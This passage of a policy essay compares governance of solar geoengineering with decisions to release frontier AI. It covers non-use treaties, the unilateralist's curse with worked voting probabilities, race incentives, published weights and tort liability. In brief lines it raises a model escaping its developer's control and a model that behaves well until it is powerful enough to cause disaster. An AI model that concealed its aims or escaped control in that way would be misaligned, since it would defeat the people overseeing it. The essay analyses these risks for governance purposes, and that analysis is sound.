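ARIA also reports that other players often overlooked those representing scientists, especially early on, and that misinformation went unchallenged and made consensus harder. Countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves could not take part on equal terms. This suggests that a few extra seats would not be enough to include vulnerable states, because a regional representative who depends on the deployers' climate models cannot independently judge how to vote.

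The organizers did find some possible starting points for cooperation, including shared principles for research and better monitoring. *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), a companion study by the Centre for Future Generations, reached a similar conclusion from four scenarios set in 2036. More than 250 policymakers, scientists, campaigners and members of the public helped develop the scenarios. A government benefits from knowing who is doing what in the atmosphere whether it wants to deploy SAI or prevent it, so states could agree to build a monitoring network before they agree on anything else.

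### Three routes to a non-use agreement

Some scholars and governments would rather use a small-group agreement to rule out SAI. The proposed non-use agreement would forbid development, outdoor tests and deployment, and would stop states from funding the technology's development, granting patents on it or supporting it in international institutions. VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues argue in *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering* that supporters need not wait for a global treaty or the consent of the great powers.

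One route starts with civil society. Campaigners, universities, science academies and research funders would impose restrictions within their own spheres, and sympathetic governments would later turn these into law. VanDeveer and colleagues model this on the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Six organizations began the campaign, a few governments sponsored it, and US policy on landmines became stricter over time even though the country never joined. These restraints have since weakened. In 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

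States could also make a regional agreement. Twelve African states negotiated the Bamako Convention, which bans imports of hazardous waste into Africa and now has 27 parties. Support for non-use is also strongest in Africa. In August 2023, the continent's environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism. African countries repeated the call at the 2024 UN Environment Assembly, where the Swiss-led plan for an expert group was the most controversial of more than twenty draft resolutions, according to *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* (McLaren and Corry, 2024). *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* (Hassan, 2025) reports that the ministers reaffirmed their position in 2025 and urged African states to seek a resolution in the UN General Assembly. The European Parliament and Vanuatu have also called for non-use.

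The remaining route VanDeveer and colleagues describe is a club of like-minded states that others can join later. Five countries signed the Schengen Agreement on open borders in 1985, and most of Europe later joined. Talks among eighteen countries led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has since joined.

These precedents are good evidence that a small group can start a large treaty, but weaker evidence that such a treaty would restrain a free driver. An African government can turn away a ship carrying toxic waste, and a European one can open its border, whatever other continents do, but neither can keep out particles that somebody else puts into the stratosphere. The nuclear treaty is a closer parallel, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of it and built weapons. That did not make the treaty useless, but one determined deployer could set the temperature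 for every member of a non-use agreement.

A regional agreement could still make deployment harder by denying the deployer airfields. The programme that Horton and colleagues examined needs bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. China and India have no territory in the southern hemisphere, so they would need help from countries in Africa, Latin America or the Pacific. The United States, France and Britain have islands in both hemispheres, so they would be harder to stop. Denying airfields could backfire if China or India went ahead using only northern bases, because cooling mainly the north would shift tropical rainfall.

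### Does precaution require non-use?

Supporters of non-use also argue that existing law supports their position. In a November 2026 article summarized by the University of Amsterdam, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues start from the duty of states to take reasonable care not to cause harm, which includes precaution according to recent advisory opinions of international courts. Precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They argue that nobody could gather that evidence safely for solar geoengineering, because only full-scale deployment would reveal the effects on the climate and ecosystems. They conclude that states should not develop the technology, test it outdoors or deploy it.

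According to the article, calls for research continue, including in UNEP's working paper, because of four misconceptions: that more research can settle problems that are not really gaps in knowledge, that precaution permits experiments, that restricting a technology silences debate about it, and that a role in governing research is as good as the power to decide.

The argument about evidence is strongest for regional rainfall. Natural variability would hide the effect of a small test, and even a large programme might have to run for decades before anyone could be sure how it had affected a monsoon. The argument is weaker for questions such as how particles clump together or react with ozone, because a small release could answer some of them, and the answers might be a reason to abandon solar geoengineering.

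Precaution is also harder to apply when both choices are dangerous. A government whose people were dying in heatwaves could argue that waiting was the reckless option. Wewerinke-Singh accepts that limiting the harm from warming above 1.5°C is the most serious argument for solar geoengineering, but replies that geoengineering would hide the warming without removing its cause, make it easier to keep emitting, and tie later generations to the programme. These are good reasons for the world as a whole to hold back, but they are less likely to persuade a free driver that expects emissions to stay high whatever it does.

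Those who favour research reply that states need knowledge even if they never intend to deploy. Trish Lavery, who led the work on the scenarios, told ARIA that a government might want to know what geoengineering means "if it's done to you". Mark Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, says that evidence alone will not resolve political disagreements, but that governments without independent research could not judge the claims of those who act. ARIA funds such research, so it has an interest in this argument. Hassan, whose organization supports public deliberation in the Global South and takes no position on deployment, worries instead that a flat ban reached through a closed process could shut down scientific inquiry and sideline the communities it is meant to protect. She adds that scholars and institutions in rich countries developed most of the 2022 proposal for non-use.

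The two camps disagree less about monitoring. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues would leave atmospheric and climate research unrestricted, so a non-use agreement could allow the satellites and sampling flights needed to monitor it. Yahav and colleagues want to test the labelled particles in very small outdoor trials, followed by coordinated releases by two or three states, but a non-use agreement would forbid both.

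### Whether capable states would join

Most of the states that have called for non-use could not deploy anyway. Ten countries have the necessary aerospace industry, and neither Vanuatu nor any African country is among them. The European Parliament can urge France and Germany to negotiate a treaty, but it cannot sign one for them. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that governments and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, which would make them less willing to give it up.

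Uncertainty could still bring some capable states in. In the five-bloc example, a ban costs the free driver 2 and saves the other blocs an average of 4.25 compared with free driving. A government that gives itself a probability p of becoming the free driver, and thinks the other four positions equally likely, gains from a ban if

4.25(1 − p) − 2p > 0,

or if p is below 68 per cent. That is almost as high as the figure of 71 per cent for the three-quarters vote. A non-use agreement is also much simpler, because nobody has to set up an assembly, weigh votes or choose λ. But the calculation assumes that a ban would stop whoever turned out to be the free driver. A government that expected the free driver to stay out would gain nothing by signing, and would give up the option of deploying itself.

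An agreement that stopped development early would at least give its members time to respond if one of them changed its mind. With no aircraft ready, that member would need years of visible work before it could cool the planet by much, and the others could use those years to offer payments or threaten sanctions. A moratorium on deployment alone would give less warning, because members could build their fleets while it lasted.

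If Horton and colleagues are right that only the United States and China could deploy against strong opposition, an agreement between the two not to deploy, and to punish anyone who did, might be enough to hold back the other eight. Getting two governments to agree would be far easier than getting thirty to. Each would also have a reason to sign, since neither could be sure of stopping the other. But the agreement would last only as long as both feared the other's programme more than they wanted one of their own. If both wanted cooling at the same time, they could deploy together, and no other state could stop them.

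## What the schemes suggest for decisions to release frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Releasing one can expose the whole world to risks such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control, so the least cautious developer can set the level of risk for everyone. This resembles free driving, and several remedies for SAI have counterparts in proposals for AI. But companies rather than states make most decisions to release AI models, and their reasons for going ahead differ from those a state would have for deploying SAI.

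### Who decides now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, and US law mostly lets each of them decide when to release a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, all three laws require large developers to adopt a framework for managing the risks of their models, publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state and file disclosure statements. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

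None of the three laws requires anyone outside the company to approve a release. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets a developer publish its transparency report when it deploys the model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so officials could learn of a new model at the same time as the public.

Illinois goes furthest, with a law signed on 6 July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, and neither California nor New York requires them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But an annual audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, and may find a breach only months after a release. The fines are also small. New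 York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Large developers there have annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would cost them less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to test the hacking abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary scheme for government access to the most capable ones. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release.

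Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them from the market. The administration then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied but said it would have preferred a different kind of launch. After more government testing, it released the model widely in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official replied that no permission was needed and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

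Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic showed OpenAI what might happen if it refused. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June. The dispute is hard to settle because no company has refused a request. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner still could not say which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

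In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a joint commitment with the White House to strengthen internal controls and use independent audits. The headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests that the commitment has little legal force. So in practice, each American developer decides for itself whether to release a model, unless the US government objects. The US government has much less power over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

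### How long one developer can hold back

A developer can also choose to hold back. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organizations under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary and that he expected such abilities to spread before long.

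Anthropic agreed, predicting that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. One developer's restraint can therefore only delay the public's exposure to such models. If the nearest rival is eight months behind and releases its model as soon as it can, the leader can protect the public for at most eight months, however long it holds back its own model. More rivals can only shorten the delay, since it ends when the first of them releases a model.

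Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June, about two months after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Organizations that already had access to Mythos Preview received a version from which Anthropic would lift some of these safeguards. Either better safeguards or pressure from rivals could explain the change of course, so the episode does not show that competition forced the release.

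AI has two advantages over stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). A developer can give a model to a bank's security team and withhold it from strangers, whereas a layer of particles shades everyone. A short delay can also permanently reduce the harm, because software that engineers repair in May will still be safer when attackers get a similar model in December.

### Costs, rivals and published weights

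Side payments are less promising for frontier AI than for SAI. SAI is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent, but it earns the deploying state no revenue, whereas developers spend billions of dollars building frontier models because they expect to sell access. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 billion in the first year after a release. A government that wanted a year's delay would have to offer at least that much, and more if customers might switch to a rival for good. The developer would have an incentive to inflate its forecast, just as a free driver paid for restraint would exaggerate how much cooling it wanted. The government would also have to pay the rivals, or customers would buy from them. New companies might then build models in the hope of being paid not to release them.

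When one developer releases a more capable model, its rivals have more reason to hurry, whereas once one state has cooled the planet, other states that want cooling have less reason to do it themselves.

Suppose two developers can each wait for more safety testing or rush. If both wait, each gains 3. If both rush, each gains 1. If only one rushes, it gains 2 and the other gets nothing. Each would rather wait as long as the other does, but neither wants to be the only one waiting. A developer that gives its rival a probability p of waiting expects 3p if it waits and

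2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

if it rushes. It should therefore wait if p is above one half. Inspections or a public commitment might give it that much confidence, without any payment.

The outcome changes if rushing alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Each developer then does better by rushing, whatever the other does, and would hold back only if rushing brought a penalty or the loss of future cooperation. People who expect an untested model to be dangerous even to its maker tend to think 2 is closer to the truth. Those who expect the winner of the race to take most of the market, or gain a military advantage, tend to favour 4. An SAI free driver is in neither position, because it wants to deploy regardless of what others do and gains nothing from their restraint.

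The most important difference is how easily a mistake can be reversed. Weitzman's assembly could vote to reduce the cooling, even if it had to do so slowly. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it much faster. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. People can then copy and modify the model on their own machines, and no vote can recall the copies. The part of Weitzman's rule that lets a quarter of the votes reverse an increase in cooling would therefore not help, leaving the high threshold for going ahead as the rule's only safeguard.

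Publication also removes the cost barrier. Training the model may have cost billions of dollars, but someone who downloads the weights pays only for the computers to run it. AI then looks more like SAI, since one party's decision affects everybody and the next user needs little money.

### When developers want the same thing but judge it differently

The free driver disagrees with other states because it has different interests. Two AI developers might both want a model released only if it would benefit the world, and still disagree about whether it would. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this kind of disagreement also produces too much unilateral action. In one of its examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet through solar geoengineering. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but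 the twentieth goes ahead because it judges the benefits to be larger.

In their model, N parties can each take an action that has the same value V for the world whoever takes it. Nobody knows V. Each party's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and a party that acts alone does so if its estimate is above zero. If V is negative and F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the probability that a given party mistakes the action for a good one is

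p = 1 − F(−V),

and the probability that at least one party makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose five developers have similar models, each can release its own, and the true value of a release is −1. Each developer estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a release would be good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent, so at least one releases a harmful model 58 per cent of the time. With twenty developers, this rises to 97 per cent. The risk is high even though no developer is selfish or biased towards release, because the most optimistic one decides whether a release happens.

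A vote gives the decision to someone nearer the middle of the group. The table shows how often the five would release a harmful model (value −1) and a beneficial one (value +1).

| Developers that must agree | Harmful model released | Beneficial model released |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| Two | 18% | 99.7% |
| Three | 3% | 97% |
| Four | 0.3% | 82% |
| Five | 0.01% | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy, and it does well here. Requiring four of the five votes instead of three prevents nearly all of the remaining harmful releases, but it also blocks another 15 per cent of the beneficial ones. If harmful and beneficial models are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if a harmful release is more than about five times as bad as a missed beneficial one. The weight λ plays a similar part in Weitzman's rule. Requiring all five to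 agree reverses the original problem, because the most pessimistic developer then decides. The group misses more than half of the beneficial releases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the vetoes in the UN Security Council.

The case for requiring a fourth vote is much stronger when the decision is whether to publish weights, because a developer whose proposal fails can try again next year, but nobody can undo publication. If the five developers voted once a year for ten years and made independent estimates each year, they would have a 27 per cent chance of publishing the harmful model under a three-vote rule, compared with 2.7 per cent under a four-vote rule. The beneficial model would pass after an average of 1.22 rounds of voting under the four-vote rule and 1.03 under the three-vote rule, so requiring the fourth vote would delay it by a little over two months on average. In practice,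 a developer that overlooks a danger once will probably overlook it again, so the gap between the rules would be smaller.

Voting also works less well when developers make the same mistakes. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, their errors might be identical, and they would then release the harmful model 16 per cent of the time under any voting rule. A shared commercial bias has a similar effect. If the hope of profit raised every developer's estimate by half a standard deviation, the chance of releasing the harmful model would rise from 58 to 84 per cent when one developer can decide alone, and from 3 to 17 per cent when three must agree.

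This is a good reason to give votes to people who do not profit from a release. Bostrom and colleagues consider doing so for other reasons. If two of three capable parties favour an action that would affect millions of people, almost all of whom oppose it, a vote among the three seems unfair. Such a vote could also be skewed, since some parties may have chosen not to develop the ability because they thought it dangerous. If only capable parties could vote, company founders who decided against building frontier models would have no vote. But Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a party that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

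### Caution without a vote

Developers might do even better by sharing what they know. If the five pooled their evidence and acted on the average of their estimates, they would release the harmful model 1.3 per cent of the time and the beneficial one 98.7 per cent of the time, both better than under a majority vote. But rivals are reluctant to share research, and some evidence, such as a method for making a weapon, is dangerous to pass on. Averaging also gives developers a reason to exaggerate when their interests differ, as it does for states declaring how much cooling they want. A developer eager to release could raise the average by reporting an inflated estimate, but in a majority vote it would still have only one vote.

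Another option needs no communication. Each developer could ask what it should believe if everyone else had decided against release, since its own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when the values of possible actions are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two parties should act only on estimates above 0.54, and each of four only on estimates above 1. If all five developers used a bar of 1, they would release the harmful model 11 per cent of the time and the beneficial one 97 per cent of the time. But a single developer raising its bar would achieve little unless its rivals did the same, since the chance of a harmful release would fall only from 58 to 51 per cent.

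Scientists have managed collective restraint before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI developers would find a similar pause harder, because each month they could lose customers as well as research time.

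Some people think the curse is the wrong thing to worry about. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against his leaking the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential to authority, in which case the curse would have partly corrected that deference.

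The objection is persuasive for actions that others can correct, and requiring competitors to approve every new AI product would be a bad idea. The objection is much weaker for publishing the weights of a model that could cause a disaster, because nobody could recall the weights after learning they were dangerous.

National rules do not remove the curse either. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone obeys national laws, the nation most optimistic about an action is the most likely to permit it. The US government's intervention over GPT-5.6 may have stopped one company from misjudging a risk, but it could not stop another government from making the same mistake.

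### Who would have to agree

The main proposals for governing AI differ in who must agree before development continues, and in what happens without that agreement. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner proposes that companies remain free to release models unless the government intervenes. He suggests that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license private bodies to audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Both ideas would make American decisions more careful, but neither would bind a foreign developer.

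The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would reverse the default. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

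Requiring both conditions protects against a few optimists but leaves open how broad the consensus must be, and that choice could decide the outcome. Suppose 100 scientists judge a project whose true value is +1, with the same independent errors as the developers had. On average, 84 would favour it. The project would pass more than 99 per cent of the time if the rule required 75 to agree, but only about 7 per cent of the time if it required 90. Scientists who wanted to delay or hasten superintelligence would therefore argue over the threshold and over who counts as an expert.

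The statement leaves enforcement to others. A prohibition in one country would bind only that country's developers, and the states most eager for superintelligence have the least reason to adopt one. The statement therefore has the same weakness as a non-use agreement that capable states decline to join. However, it is a short public statement, so it would be unfair to judge it as a treaty.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose instead, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), that a group of democratic countries invest in one project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The model is Intelsat, the organization through which states jointly built and owned the first global satellite communications network. In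 Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill writes that the project's two main purposes should be to have a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

A monopoly would reduce the unilateralist's curse even without a vote. In the earlier example, going from five independent developers to one lowers the chance of a harmful release from 58 to 16 per cent. If China ran a second project outside the organization, the chance would be 29 per cent. Majority votes among several members with independent judgement could lower the chance further.

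The weights make that last step doubtful. MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so it could win any simple majority alone. If a release needed two thirds, it would have to persuade partners with another 15 per cent, and the others could approve nothing without it. That would be more control than it has in the IMF, where it can block the most important decisions but cannot pass one alone. Under the compromise Forethought describes, other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States would run the project from day to day. The restraint on the leading country therefore depends on whether releases are among those decisions.

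The same problem arose with extra votes for the SAI free driver, which would join willingly only if it could dictate the result. But frontier AI is so expensive that the United States might accept some limits in an AGI project in return for its partners' money, chips and electricity. An SAI free driver has no comparable need for partners.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wants governments to intervene earlier. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, but keep access to safe current AI applications. This has an advantage over voting on releases, because a dangerous model could escape its developer's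 control or be stolen before the vote.

Like a pact between the same two powers on SAI, the AI treaty would need few founders, and together they could put pressure on everyone else. They would have a stronger hold over outsiders than the founders of an SAI pact, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced AI chips. A coalition that controlled the supply could make a large rival programme very difficult, whereas several states could offer an SAI deployer a suitable airfield.

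Whether the treaty would enforce itself depends on what its members believe about superhuman AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that if anyone builds it with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. A government that accepted this would expect to lose by cheating, even if nobody caught it. It would mainly need to know that others were also holding back, as in the case where rushing alone is worth only 2. As in the other case, a government that thought the risk was small and the military advantage large would cheat unless the expected penalty was large enough. Better evidence of danger could therefore remove much of the conflict over superintelligence, whereas more agreement on the science would not end the conflict over SAI.

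The parties would still have to verify compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and thousands of specialized chips. But while observers can tell that an aircraft is spraying sulfur, a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the chips or the records of their use. Research on better training methods would be even harder to detect, much like small outdoor experiments in SAI. Such research could also reduce the number of chips needed to cheat, so the limits might have to become stricter over time.

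### Liability when no company could pay

Even without a treaty, courts can order a company to pay for harm and can seize its assets, while a state can usually avoid the courts of other states. Liability therefore looks more practical for AI than for SAI. The law professor Gabriel Weil would make it the centre of AI governance. His summary of the argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two weaknesses in current US law. Victims must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, only in limited circumstances. Weil would introduce strict liability and make punitive damages easier to obtain. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models gained dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

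An insurance requirement of this kind resembles a premium that rises with each unit of cooling. The developer would pay more for greater risk before any harm occurred, and an insurer would want to examine the model before setting a price.

But neither the company nor its insurer could pay for a catastrophe. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $50 million and it has a financial reason to consider only 5 per cent of the expected harm.

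Weil's answer is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. An AI system might, for example, disable a hospital network in a way that could easily have spread to a whole country's infrastructure. The court would award the hospital its losses and add punitive damages for the disaster that nearly happened. If a catastrophe has probability P_c and would cost H, the developer can pay at most W, and a near miss has probability P_n, the punitive damages should be

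P_c × (H − W) / P_n.

If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, this comes to $95 billion, which the developer could just about afford. Its expected liability would rise by $950 million, enough to make up the shortfall.

Such an award would face legal trouble. If the near miss did $100 million of damage, the punitive part would be 950 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by factors of a thousand. This is harder than deciding whether SAI caused a drought, because climate scientists have records of past droughts.

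Weil's method also fails if smaller accidents are too rare. With a near-miss probability of 1 in 1,000, the damages would have to be $950 billion, almost twice what the company is worth. In general, the company can pay the required sum only if near misses are at least

(H − W) / W

times as likely as the catastrophe, which is 19 times in this example. Insurance that doubled the money available would reduce the figure to 9. For human extinction, no amount of money would be enough. Writing for LawAI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with risks that are unlikely to give such warnings. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a disaster would be a risk of this kind.

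He also accepts that liability cannot cover the harm a developer does by speeding up the race. A company that releases a much better model may lead its rivals to cut their safety testing, but he thinks it would be neither fair nor feasible to make the first company pay for what the others then do.

Strict liability could also discourage some useful releases, for the same reason that it can lead an SAI deployer to choose no cooling at all. A developer would pay for the harm it caused but could charge users for only part of the benefit they received. The effect would be greatest for published weights, because the developer could earn little from other people's copies, might have to pay for the harm they did, and could not withdraw them after the first accident. This would strongly deter a developer from publishing a dangerous model if it expected courts to trace the harm back to it and had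 enough money to lose.
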